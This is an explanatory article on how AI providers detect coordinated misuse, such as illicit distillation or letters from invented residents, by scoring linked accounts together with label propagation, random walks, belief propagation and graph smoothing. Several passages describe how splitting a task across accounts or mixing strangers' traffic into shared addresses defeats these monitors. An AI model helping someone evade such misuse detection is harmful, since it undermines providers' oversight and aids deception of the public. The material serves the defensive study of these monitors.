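# Scoring linked accounts together to detect coordinated misuse of AI services, and how deliberate linking defeats it

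## What is coordinated misuse of an AI service, and why score linked accounts together?

Coordinated misuse of an AI service is the use of several accounts, all serving one operator or one plan, to break the service's rules. An operator might spread requests over many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them (illicit distillation), or to write propaganda under the names of invented people. Providers often respond by banning the accounts as a group. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removes whole networks at once, banning several thousand and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week.

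A provider has to find a network before banning it, and guilt-by-association scoring is one way to do that. The provider scores each account on its own behaviour, then raises or lowers that score based on the accounts it is linked to, for instance through a shared payment card. The method assumes that linked accounts tend to be alike, which is often true of people who never thought about their links but may not hold for an offender who has.

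The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, or opening extra accounts, to avoid detection or get round the product's safeguards. It also forbids using a different account to get round a ban. Simply having several accounts, such as one for work and one for private use, breaks neither rule.

### What an account is, and what the provider sees

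An account may belong to one person typing into a chat window, or to a company whose software calls the model through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another). The software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters. One key may carry requests from a lone programmer or from the million customers of a popular app. Anthropic's policy counts all of these people as users, including those who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product.

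A provider has to decide whom to punish for misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, without requiring it, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address that stays the same for the same person. With the identifier, OpenAI can block one end user without affecting the rest of the business. Without it, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model if its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level and continue after a warning, usually for seven days. So a single "account" can combine one person who misuses the service with many who don't, even before anyone links it to another account.

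The provider sees the text of the requests, their timing, the network address (IP address) they come from, the means of payment and the technical data sent with each request (metadata). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced several distillation campaigns to their operators using evidence that included matching network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. However, the provider cannot see who is sending the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests carried the victim's key.

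### One task, ten accounts

In an invented case, a town council plans a tram line, and an operator wants to stop it by making the council believe that dozens of residents object. The operator opens ten accounts. One asks for a plain summary of the published plan, and another asks which kinds of objection a council has to take into account. The other eight ask for five letters each, with every letter written as if by a different resident, such as a retired teacher who dreads the noise or a shopkeeper worried about deliveries.

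An honest resident might send any one of these requests, and someone who helps elderly neighbours with their paperwork might well ask for five letters. The offence lies in the forty letters taken together, which come from people who do not exist and mislead the council about how much opposition there is. Anthropic's policy bans using invented people to mislead others about "how widely a view is held".

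A monitor that scores one account at a time will give all ten a low score, and making it more sensitive doesn't help much. A threshold low enough to flag these accounts would also flag nearly everyone who wants help with a letter to the council. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about harmful tasks in general: when honest users also ask for each of the pieces, a better classifier of single requests cannot identify which requests belong to an attack. The monitor lacks information about how the accounts are related, which no single account contains.

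Real campaigns follow the same pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and ground its insights in real data. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, as a mark of the distillation campaigns it reported in 2026.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) divided hacking exercises among AI agents so that each agent's share looked like ordinary engineering work. Their first monitor, a small 2025 model (GPT-4.1 mini), read one transcript at a time. It caught essentially all attacks carried out step by step inside one conversation. When the steps were in separate transcripts, as if from separate accounts, it caught about 20% of attacks at modest false-alarm rates.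 A second monitor, which compared similar transcripts across accounts, caught the split attacks about 30% earlier, although this advantage shrank as the researchers added more innocent traffic.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted fifty accounts in logs of real chats. Together the accounts collected answers to maths problems, with each sending no more requests than an ordinary user. Monitors that judged each account separately caught this campaign in at most 1% of weeks, while a monitor that looked for groups with jointly unusual requests caught it in 93%. The failure of the single-account monitors is the more reliable result. The 93% overstates how well the group monitor would work in practice, because the planted accounts made up at least a seventh of the accounts monitored, a far larger share than a real provider is likely to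 face.

Following each user over a longer period helps against an offender who stays in one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested defences of this kind. They rely on the assumption that the provider can trace all the requests back to one user, which fails when the offender spreads them across ten accounts.

### Accounts as a graph

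The provider can represent the relations between accounts in an account graph. Each account is a node, and a link joins two accounts that share a recorded detail, such as a payment card, a device, a network address or a pattern of requests. Each link has a weight. A shared card would normally get more weight than a shared network address, since everyone in a public library may have the same address.

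An account's own score is the risk score based on its own behaviour. The provider then adjusts that score using the scores of linked accounts, and the result is the smoothed score. For example, if an account has an own score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accounts sharing its card average 0.7, a method that weights both numbers equally would give it a smoothed score of 0.45. The same method would lower an account's score from 0.7 to 0.45 if its linked accounts averaged 0.2.

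Smoothing spreads suspicion between accounts but does not create it. If all ten accounts in the tram case have low scores of their own, their average is also low, however many cards they share. The process needs a starting point, typically a seed, which is an account the provider already knows to be guilty or harmless. For example, the council might notice that one letter comes from a street that doesn't exist, and the provider might trace it to one of the ten accounts. Suspicion can then spread from that account to the others through the shared card. The group monitors in the two experiments instead look for a joint pattern and don't need a known offender.

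Whether smoothing raises the right accounts' scores depends on which accounts are linked. Homophily is the tendency of linked accounts to have the same label, guilty or harmless, which makes a link to a guilty account a reason for suspicion. Heterophily is the tendency of linked accounts to have different labels. An operator who mixes strangers' traffic into the same accounts and network addresses increases heterophily, and smoothing then lowers the scores of guilty accounts and raises those of harmless ones.

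The useful measure of homophily compares the share of guilty accounts among the neighbours of guilty accounts with their share in the whole population. Measuring homophily across the whole graph can mislead, because nearly all accounts on a large service are harmless. Nearly all links therefore join two harmless accounts, and the graph will look strongly homophilous even if every guilty account has only harmless neighbours.

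### Common control and resemblance

Linked accounts can be alike because one operator controls them or because independent people resemble each other. The reason for the similarity determines what a provider may fairly do about the link.

Suppose ten real residents oppose the tram line. They belong to the same association, and on the evening before the deadline they sit in the library and ask an AI model for help with their letters. Their requests come from the same network address, within the same hour, and on the same subject. On those three signals, the residents look the same as the operator's ten accounts, although they have done nothing wrong.

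If the provider has good evidence that one operator runs all ten accounts, proof against one account is proof against the person behind the other nine. Banning only the exposed account would leave that person free to carry on, so common control can justify action against the whole group. Resemblance alone can't justify a ban, because a resident who happens to write like an offender has had no part in the offence. The likeness may make guilt somewhat more probable, so a reviewer should look more closely at the account, but any ban must be based on what the reviewer finds there.

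For minor, reversible measures such as an identity check, it seems right that only the probability should count, wherever it comes from. This is less convincing for bans, even if one considers losing a chat account a mild penalty, partly because a mistake about resemblance affects everyone in the group, so a provider that misjudges the residents' association bans all ten members at once.

Innocent groups that look coordinated are also common. Khilar mentions students who send the same homework problems before a deadline and company scripts that send near-identical requests from several accounts. In one of Khilar's tests, harmless groups ran a public set of school maths problems through the model from three or ten accounts, as someone comparing AI models might. These groups set off the detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

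Khilar also states a limit that applies however well a detector analyzes the requests. Suppose that in a share π of weeks some innocent group behaves exactly as a campaign would, and that a detector catches a campaign with probability p. The detector must then also flag the innocent group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least π × p of the weeks without a campaign. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, p can be at most α/π. For example, if such a group appears in half of all weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector catches at most 2% of campaigns. Exceeding this limit requires another kind of evidence that differs between the campaign and the innocent group, and evidence of common control is the obvious candidate.

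However, the provider never directly observes who controls the accounts. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests a service can link from those whose answers one party actually pools, and the two groups may differ. A provider that links too little splits an attack into pieces that look harmless, while linking too much merges unrelated people into what looks like an attack. Even a shared payment card doesn't prove common control, since families share cards and thieves steal them.

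### Why rare guilt makes for many false alarms

A false positive is a harmless account that the provider flags, and a false negative is a guilty account that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of guilty accounts among all the accounts examined.

Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts are guilty, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor that flags 90% of guilty accounts and 1% of harmless ones would catch 90 offenders and miss 10. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless accounts, so about 92% of the accounts it flags would be harmless.

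Now suppose the provider applies the same monitor only to 160 accounts that share a card with a known offender, and that 60 of them are guilty.

| | All accounts | Accounts linked to a known offender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 100 |
| Guilty and flagged | 90 | 54 |
| Harmless and flagged (false positives) | 999 | 1 |
| Precision | 8% | 98% |

The monitor is the same in both columns, so a flag always multiplies the odds of guilt by 90 (90% divided by 1%), but the odds start at 60 to 100 among the linked accounts instead of 1 to 999. This is the main reason to score linked accounts together. When homophily holds, the accounts linked to an offender are a small group with a high base rate, so even weak evidence can make guilt likely.

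The 98% precision depends on the monitor wrongly flagging only 1% of the 100 harmless accounts in the linked group. If those accounts write the same kind of letters as the offenders, the monitor might flag 30 of them instead of one, and precision would fall to 64%. Linking also doesn't improve detection of the 40 offenders, out of 100, who have no link to a known offender.

Published figures show that providers ban some harmless accounts, but not how often. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. That rate is weak evidence about the millions who never appealed, since some were surely guilty and others may just have opened an account elsewhere.

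Anyone judging this defence has to answer two questions. Does spreading suspicion between linked accounts find coordinated misuse on real services, where such misuse is very rare? And how much of that benefit remains once offenders know about the method and choose their links accordingly?

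## How does a risk score spread from one account to another?

Averaging an account's score with its neighbours' scores accounts for only one link, but suspicion can spread further. Suppose account X shares a payment card with Y, and Y shares a device with Z. Proof against X makes Y more suspect, which makes Z more suspect, and Z's new score is then a reason to revise Y's again. A guilt-by-association algorithm has to find a set of scores that no longer change when each is updated from its neighbours' scores.

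Label propagation, random walks with restarts and belief propagation are three well-known ways to spread a risk score between linked accounts. Koutra et al. (2011), in *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches*, proved that random walks with restarts, belief propagation and semi-supervised learning (the family that includes label propagation) lead to similar matrix equations. In practice, the methods differ mostly in what the provider must know at the start and in what happens around a hub, a shared item that links very many accounts.

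### Label propagation from fixed seeds

Label propagation starts from labelled accounts, called seeds, whose scores stay fixed at 1 for a guilty account and 0 for a harmless one. Every other account can start with any score, such as 0. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces each unlabelled account's score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, until the scores stop changing.

Suppose four accounts, G, X, Y and H, are joined in that order by links of weight 1. G is a proven offender, and the provider has verified that H is harmless. After one round X has a score of 0.5 and Y still has 0. After two rounds Y has 0.25, and after three X has 0.625. The scores settle at 0.67 for X and 0.33 for Y, where each is the average of its two neighbours' scores. If the link between G and X is a shared card and gets a weight of 3, the scores settle at 0.86 for X and 0.43 for Y.

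*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) showed that the settled scores are unique in a connected graph, and that they minimise the weighted sum of squared differences across links while the seeds' scores stay fixed. The scores can also be read as probabilities. If a token starts on X and moves along a random link at each step, with heavier links more likely to be picked, X's score is the probability that the token reaches a guilty seed before a harmless one.

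If the provider has no harmless seeds, the token can only end at a guilty one, so every account with a path to G gets a score of 1. In the row of four, removing H raises the scores of both X and Y to 1. Label propagation therefore requires trusted accounts in the right parts of the graph as well as a list of banned accounts.

Even with both kinds of seed, flagging every account above 0.5 can mislabel many accounts. Zhu and colleagues found that on real data this rule tends to put far too many items under one label, because the link weights are often poor estimates of what matters. They advise against "fully trust[ing]" the graph, and rescale the scores to account for the share of each label that the user expects. An AI service would therefore need to estimate the share of its accounts that are guilty, which is hard when undetected offenders look like ordinary customers in the records.

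This basic form of label propagation also ignores any score that another classifier has given an unlabelled account. To include those scores, Zhu and colleagues proposed attaching an extra node to each unlabelled account and fixing the node's value at the classifier's score. The extra node then acts as one more neighbour.

### Random walks that restart at known offenders

A provider that has only a list of banned accounts can use a random walk with restart. The token now starts on a banned account. At each step it follows a random link with probability α, or jumps back to a banned account with probability 1 − α. An account's score is the long-run share of time the token spends there. Without the jumps, the starting account would eventually stop affecting the token's position, and in an ordinary two-way graph the scores would reflect only the number and weight of each account's links.

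Records of shared items form a graph with two kinds of node, accounts on one side and cards, devices and network addresses on the other. *BiRank* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for such graphs. It alternates between passing scores from accounts to the items they use and passing scores from items back to accounts. It divides each contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts (or their total link weights, if links have different weights), which reduces the influence of nodes with many links.

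He and colleagues tested BiRank on predicting which items would become popular and on recommendations. Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, applied it to fraud. In their network, insurance claims take the place of accounts, and the policyholders, brokers, experts and garages involved in the claims take the place of shared items. Only claims can be fraudulent, so the starting suspicion comes from known fraudulent claims alone. Translated to accounts, their update rules are:

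- Item score = the sum, over the accounts that use the item, of weight × account score ÷ √(account's links × item's links).
- Account score = α × the same kind of sum over the account's items + (1 − α) × seed value, where the seed value is 1 for a known offender and 0 for everyone else.

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues illustrated the rules with α = 0.85. With that value, if a known offender shares a card with one other account and neither has any other links, the offender's score settles at 0.575 and the other account's at 0.425. If the offender instead shares a library's network address with 99 other accounts, each of those accounts gets only 0.0085, a fiftieth as much. A link through a widely shared item therefore counts as weak evidence, and nobody has to mark the library as a special case.

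The adjustment matters because real networks contain enormous hubs, such as an expert in the insurance data who was linked to 125,951 claims. He et al. note that ordinary random-walk methods tend to favour such hubs, which the token visits often just because so many links lead to them.

BiRank's scores are good for ranking accounts but aren't probabilities of guilt. In the library example, the offender's score is about 0.16, although the provider is certain of its guilt. The insurance version also starts a claim that investigators have cleared at 0, the same as one nobody has examined, so evidence of innocence doesn't lower the scores nearby. Label propagation does use such evidence.

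He and colleagues proved that the scores settle at the same values wherever they start, as long as the seeds have some influence. They found that ten rounds are usually enough. The work in each round grows in proportion to the number of links, so the method is practical for a service with millions of accounts.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation treats each link as evidence, with its strength set by a coupling table. Under homophily, where linked accounts tend to be alike, the table might give an account a 0.8 probability of being guilty if its neighbour is guilty, and 0.2 if its neighbour is harmless.

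The algorithm begins with each account's own score, read as a probability of guilt. It then runs the following steps again and again:

1. For each link, it uses the coupling table to turn what it knows about one account into a message about the other, which consists of one number for "guilty" and one for "harmless".
2. For each account, it multiplies the own score by all the incoming "guilty" numbers, and does the same for "harmless".
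3. It rescales the two products so that they add up to 1.

A message from account X to account Y leaves out whatever X received from Y. Otherwise Y's own risk score would return to Y and count as new evidence.

An account with a 0.9 probability of guilt sends a "guilty" value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and a "harmless" value of 0.26. A neighbour with a neutral score of 0.5 and no other links then ends up at 0.74. With two such links, the neighbour reaches 0.74² ÷ (0.74² + 0.26²), or about 0.89, whereas averaging the two messages would have given 0.74. Belief propagation accumulates evidence, which is correct when the evidence is independent. But if the two linked accounts are suspect only because the same stolen card turned up on both, the method counts one fact twice.

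Belief propagation is exact on graphs without loops. On a graph with loops, information can travel around a loop and be counted again as if it were new evidence. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues, 2014) notes that Judea Pearl, who invented the method, warned against using it indiscriminately on such graphs. It often gives accurate results on them, but sometimes the scores never settle. This matters for account graphs because three accounts that share a card form a loop if the provider links them directly to one another.

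A linear approximation makes the problem manageable. Measure every score as its distance from neutral, so that 0.6 becomes 0.1 and 0.3 becomes −0.2. Write q for the list of own scores in this form, p for the list of final scores, and W for the matrix that holds the strength of the pull along each link. If the scores stay close to neutral and the couplings are weak, multiplying evidence is nearly the same as adding it. Leaving out the small correction for returning messages, the scores then satisfy

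p = q + Wp.

Each account's final score is its own initial score plus the sum of its neighbours' final scores, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If q is the list of initial scores, p the list of final scores and W the matrix of link weights, then p = q + Wp. Solving for p gives p = (I − W)⁻¹q, where I is the identity matrix. This equals q + Wq + W²q + …, where Wq is the suspicion that arrives over one link, W²q is the suspicion that arrives over two, and so on.

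The repeated updates converge from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius determines whether repeated multiplication by W makes the scores die away or grow. Gatterbauer and colleagues also give tests that are easier to compute. For example, the updates are certain to converge if the pulls on each account, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 1.

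For three accounts that all pull on each other with strength w, the spectral radius is 2w, so the scores settle only if w is below 0.5. Suppose one account starts at 0.1 above neutral and the other two start at neutral. With w at 0.25, the first account settles at 0.12 and the others at 0.04. With w at 0.45, they settle at about 0.38 and 0.31, because the initial score passes between the accounts many more times before its effect fades. Strong pulls can also produce final scores that correspond to probabilities above 1, so the linear version is safer for ranking accounts than for estimating probabilities.

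Hubs make this condition stricter for the whole graph. A card or address linked to 10,000 accounts gives an account-and-item graph a spectral radius of at least 100 before any scaling. If every link has the same pull, that pull must then be below 0.01, even on links that provide the best evidence. The provider can avoid this by giving links to hubs less weight.

The linear version gives nearly the same results as ordinary belief propagation where its assumptions hold. In one test by Gatterbauer and colleagues, it took 4 seconds on a graph that took ordinary belief propagation 40 minutes, and more than 99.9% of the labels agreed. *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs* (Koutra, 2015) reports a smaller speedup on a very large graph of web pages, where a two-label linear version reached its best accuracy after 84 minutes and ordinary belief propagation needed 151.

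### The smoothing problem

The effects of linking are easiest to follow in a method that starts from own scores and has an exact solution for any set of links with positive weights. Write sᵢ for the own score of account i, fᵢ for its smoothed score, and wᵢⱼ for the weight of the link between accounts i and j. The smoothed scores are the values of f that minimise

Σ (fᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

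The first sum runs over all accounts and penalises smoothed scores that stray from the account's own behaviour. The second runs over all links, counting each once, and penalises differences between linked accounts' smoothed scores. The smoothing strength λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first.

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each fᵢ to zero. This gives

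fᵢ = (sᵢ + λ × the sum of wᵢⱼfⱼ over the neighbours) ÷ (1 + λdᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total weight of the account's links. In other words, the smoothed score is a weighted average in which the account's own score has weight 1 and each neighbour's smoothed score has weight λwᵢⱼ. This is very close to the extra node that Zhu and colleagues attached to each account.

All these equations fit into one formula with the help of the graph Laplacian L. The Laplacian is a square table with a row and a column for every account. Its diagonal holds the total link weights dᵢ, and the entry for two different accounts is −wᵢⱼ, or 0 if they have no link. Multiplying L by a list of scores gives, for each account, the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours. The smoothed scores are then

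f = (I + λL)⁻¹s.

Koutra derives the same formula, in different notation, for semi-supervised learning. BiRank also minimises a sum of this kind, but first divides each score by the square root of the node's number of links. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Heterophily* (Gatterbauer, 2014) shows that label propagation is a limiting case, reached by making the penalty for departing from a seed's label infinite and removing the first penalty for all other accounts.

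Engineers use this formula to remove noise from measurements taken across a network, and the same reasoning applies to risk scores. An account's own score is a noisy measurement of its true risk. Averaging the scores of neighbouring accounts partly cancels their errors if the accounts really are alike, but blurs real differences if they aren't.

At λ = 0 the links have no effect, and every account keeps its own score. As λ becomes very large, all accounts in a connected group approach the plain average of the group's own scores. Suppose hubs join 100,000 accounts into a single group, in which 100 guilty accounts have own scores of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1. Very strong smoothing would give every account a score of about 0.101. The useful values of λ lie in between, and the provider must find them by testing on accounts whose labels it knows.

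### Three accounts, worked in full

Accounts A, B and C are all linked to each other with weight 1. A has an own score of 0.9, while B and C have 0.3 each. The provider sets λ to 1 and flags every account with a score above 0.4. If it used only the accounts' own scores, it would flag only A.

Each account has two links of weight 1, so the Laplacian has 2 in every diagonal position and −1 everywhere else. Adding the identity matrix turns the 2s into 3s. The inverse of the resulting matrix has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else, so each smoothed score is half the account's own score plus a quarter of each of the other two:

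- A: ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.60
- B: ¼ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.45
- C: ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45

B and C now cross the threshold, and A's score has fallen by a third.

The smoothed scores have the lowest total penalty of any set of scores: 0.135 in the first sum and 0.045 in the second, or 0.18 in total. If each account kept its own score, the first sum would be zero, but A would differ from B and from C by 0.6, making the second sum 0.72. If all three accounts scored 0.5, the second sum would be zero and the first would be 0.24.

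A restart walk gives the same answer here if it restarts from each account's own score instead of from seeds, continuing with probability ⅔ and restarting with probability ⅓. Koutra shows that the two methods can agree exactly whenever all accounts have the same number of links.

The average score is 0.5 before and after smoothing, because A loses 0.30 while B and C gain 0.15 each. The Laplacian formula never changes the sum of the scores in a connected group, and no smoothed score can rise above the group's highest own score or fall below its lowest. Linear belief propagation has neither property. If all three accounts had own scores of 0.55, smoothing would leave them there, while linear belief propagation with a pull of 0.25 would raise them all to 0.60. Three mildly suspicious accounts therefore get higher scores if they share a card, which may suit coordinated misuse better. However,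 three accounts at 0.45 would drop to 0.40, because the method moves these scores further from the neutral point in either direction, so the choice of that point matters a great deal.

For the three accounts, smoothing divides each score's distance from the average of 0.5 by 1 + 3λ, which is 4 when λ is 1. The 3 is an eigenvalue of the Laplacian. *Graph Filters for Signal Processing and Machine Learning on Graphs* (2022) gives the general rule that smoothing divides each component of the scores by 1 plus λ times the matching eigenvalue. Patterns that change abruptly from neighbour to neighbour have large eigenvalues, so they shrink the most.

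| Smoothing strength λ | A | B and C | Accounts above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A, B and C |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A, B and C |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | A, B and C |

B and C reach the threshold when λ is ⅓. Their behaviour is the same whatever λ is, so whether the provider flags them depends on the value it chose. The choice of threshold matters just as much. With a threshold of 0.65, the provider would flag A without smoothing and no accounts with it.

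If one operator runs all three accounts, smoothing at λ = 1 correctly flags B and C, which the provider would otherwise have missed, but both are false positives if they belong to residents who used the same library as A.

In the favourable case, all three accounts carry the same risk, and their own scores contain independent errors of equal typical size. The weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ then reduce the typical error by about 39%. Errors that the accounts share don't shrink at all. If the monitor wrongly treats a certain kind of request as dangerous, and all three accounts send it, combining their scores doesn't correct the mistake.

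A large service can't compute the inverse directly, because with a million accounts the matrix (I + λL)⁻¹ would have up to a trillion entries. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (2025) lists several standard approximations, such as the conjugate gradient method, which improves a trial solution step by step. The provider can also apply the weighted-average rule to every account repeatedly until the scores settle. In the example, the scores start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The first round lowers A's score to (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.5, and later rounds raise it to 0.60.

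### Positive weights only pull scores together

Smoothing, label propagation and restart walks all assume homophily. In the smoothing problem, the penalty λwᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a link with a positive weight can only draw them closer together. If A gains a link to an account with a lower smoothed score, A's smoothed score always falls, whatever the reason for the link.

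Before relying on the scores, a provider can check whether misusing accounts link to each other more often than chance would predict, at least among accounts whose labels it knows. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, count the links between fraudulent claims and divide by the number expected if links were unrelated to the labels. They do the same for links between fraudulent and other claims. In their small invented network, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.28, so fraudulent claims link to each other more often than chance would predict and to other claims less often. They recommend BiRank for networks with this pattern.

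Giving negative weights to links that join unlike accounts can break the smoothing problem. If two accounts share a link of weight −1 and λ is 1, the second sum falls faster than the first sum grows as their scores move apart. Scores of 10 and −10 therefore give a lower total than scores of 1 and −1, scores of 100 and −100 give a lower total still, and there is no minimum. Gatterbauer describes a sounder version for scores centred on zero, which keeps the weight positive but penalises (fᵢ + fⱼ)² instead of (fᵢ − fⱼ)². This pushes the two scores towards opposite signs.

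Belief propagation is more flexible because its coupling table can describe other relations. Gatterbauer and colleagues give an example from online auctions, where accomplices trade with honest people to build a good reputation and then use it to help fraudsters. Each row of their table shows how strongly one type of person tends to link to each of the others.

| | Honest | Accomplice | Fraudster |
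|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accomplice | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Fraudster | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With this table, a link to a fraudster mainly suggests that an account is an accomplice, and a link to an accomplice is evidence of fraud. Gatterbauer shows that a program can estimate the numbers in the table from a few known labels. On a test graph of 10,000 nodes, of which 80 had labels, the method labelled nodes with an accuracy of 0.96 using the estimated numbers and 0.98 using the true ones. The same table held for every link in that graph. This may not be true for an AI service, because a shared address can link two accounts of one operator in one place and an offender and a stranger in another.

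## How can links be added to a model that already scores each account?

The smoothing formula adjusts each account's own score after the model has produced it. A provider that trains its own risk model on past cases can instead include the links when fitting the model. The data then help determine how much of an account's risk its behaviour explains and how much is left for its links to explain.

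A common starting point is logistic regression, which works with log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, +3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%. The model multiplies each feature of an account, such as its age or its requests per hour, by a coefficient and adds up the results:

log-odds of account i = b + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

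The constant b is the same for all accounts. Fitting the model means finding the values of b and the coefficients β that make the known labels most probable.

### An extra term for every account

Li, Levina and Zhu (2016), in *Prediction models for network-linked data*, replace the shared constant b with a separate term αᵢ for each account. With n accounts and p features, the model now has n + p unknown numbers and only n labels, so the labels alone can't determine them. The links supply the missing information. The method looks for the α and β that maximise

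log-likelihood of the labels − λ Σ wᵢⱼ(αᵢ − αⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all links. Li and colleagues write the penalty for links of equal weight; the weights wᵢⱼ work as they do in the smoothing formula.

The term αᵢ captures factors that affect an account's risk, are missing from its features and tend to be similar in linked accounts, such as an operator's hidden plan. The link penalty applies only to the α terms, so linked accounts that behave differently can still get different scores. Suppose two linked accounts both have an α of 1, while their features contribute +2 and −2. Their log-odds are 3 and −1, or probabilities of 95% and 27%, and the link penalty is zero. Plain smoothing would have pulled those two scores together.

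A high α doesn't show why linked accounts are alike. Li and colleagues point out that observational data generally can't show whether similar people form links or linked people become similar, and that prediction doesn't require knowing which. Likewise, α can't distinguish accounts under common control from accounts that merely resemble each other.

### Why the model needs a small second penalty

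The link penalty is zero whenever all accounts in a connected group have the same α, however large that α is. In a logistic model, this can prevent the fitting procedure from converging. If an account has no links and its label is "guilty", raising its α always makes the label more probable without adding any penalty, so α grows without limit. The same happens to a connected group if every label in it is "guilty", as may be the case for banned networks in a provider's records.

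Li and colleagues therefore subtract a second penalty, λγ Σ αᵢ², to discourage very large values of α. Here γ is a small positive number (0.01 in their logistic simulations). For an unlinked guilty account whose features contribute nothing, a λγ of 0.01 would stop α at about 2.8, giving a probability of 94%.

If all the accounts in each connected group come from one country, and the model has a feature for country, the data alone can't separate the country's effect on risk from the group's α. The second penalty, with γ above zero, ensures that the linear version of the model always has a single best answer. That answer may still be wrong, so a provider should be wary of reading much into a coefficient for a feature that hardly varies within groups.

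### Scoring a new account

A new account has no label, so the provider can't fit its α term directly. Li and colleagues keep the old accounts' α terms fixed and choose the new ones that minimise the link penalty. A single new account gets the weighted average of its neighbours' α terms. If several new accounts are linked to each other, the method solves for their α terms together, which amounts to label propagation with the old α terms as fixed seeds.

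For example, a new account might share a card (weight 3) with an account whose α is 2, and a network address (weight 1) with one whose α is −0.4. Its own α is then (3 × 2 − 0.4) ÷ 4 = 1.4. If its features contribute −2.5, its log-odds are −1.1 and its probability of guilt is 25%, compared with 8% from the features alone. A new account with no links gets an α of 0 if the provider keeps the small second penalty, so its score depends only on its features.

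The provider can also include unlabelled accounts in the penalty from the start, which Li and colleagues call the semi-supervised setting. This probably suits an AI service better, since few of its accounts have reliable labels and many paths between known offenders run through accounts nobody has examined.

### What the links added in a test on students

Li and colleagues tested the method on a large survey in which American teenagers named their friends. They first predicted how many school clubs each student belonged to. Ordinary regression had a typical error of 1.217 clubs with no features and 1.219 with all ten, so the features did not improve the prediction. Using the friendships alone reduced the error by about 5%, to 1.157.

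They then predicted when students first tried marijuana, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one feature, whether the student had ever smoked a cigarette, adding friendships raised the score from 0.657 to 0.709. With five features, adding friendships raised it from 0.727 to 0.748. The gain was less than half as large with five features, so a provider with a strong model of individual behaviour should expect less from links than one with a weak model.

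The method also outperformed ordinary regression in simulations with three groups of people, even when about a third of the links wrongly joined people from different groups. Those false links were random, and the students had no reason to name friends who would mislead a model, so the two tests provide little evidence about how the method would perform against offenders who choose their links.

### Squared and absolute penalties

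Squaring the differences penalises large ones very heavily. *Network Lasso* (Hallac, Leskovec and Boyd, 2015) penalises the size of the difference without squaring it. For one number per account, the penalty is λ Σ wᵢⱼ|αᵢ − αⱼ|.

Two accounts with own log-odds of +3 and −3, joined by a link of weight 1, show how the two penalties differ when λ is 0.2. Measuring the fit by squared error, as in the smoothing formula, keeps the arithmetic exact. By symmetry, the adjusted log-odds are +a and −a. The squared penalty gives a total of 2(a − 3)² + 0.2 × (2a)², which is smallest at a = 2.14, so each account moves by about 0.86. The absolute penalty gives 2(a − 3)² + 0.2 × 2a, which is smallest at a = 2.9, so each account moves by 0.1. The more suspicious account's probability falls from 95.3% to 89.5% under the squared penalty and to 94.8% under the absolute penalty.

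| Own log-odds | Squared penalty: each account moves by | Absolute penalty: each account moves by |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| +0.35 and −0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +3 and −3 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| +6 and −6 | 1.71 | 0.1 |

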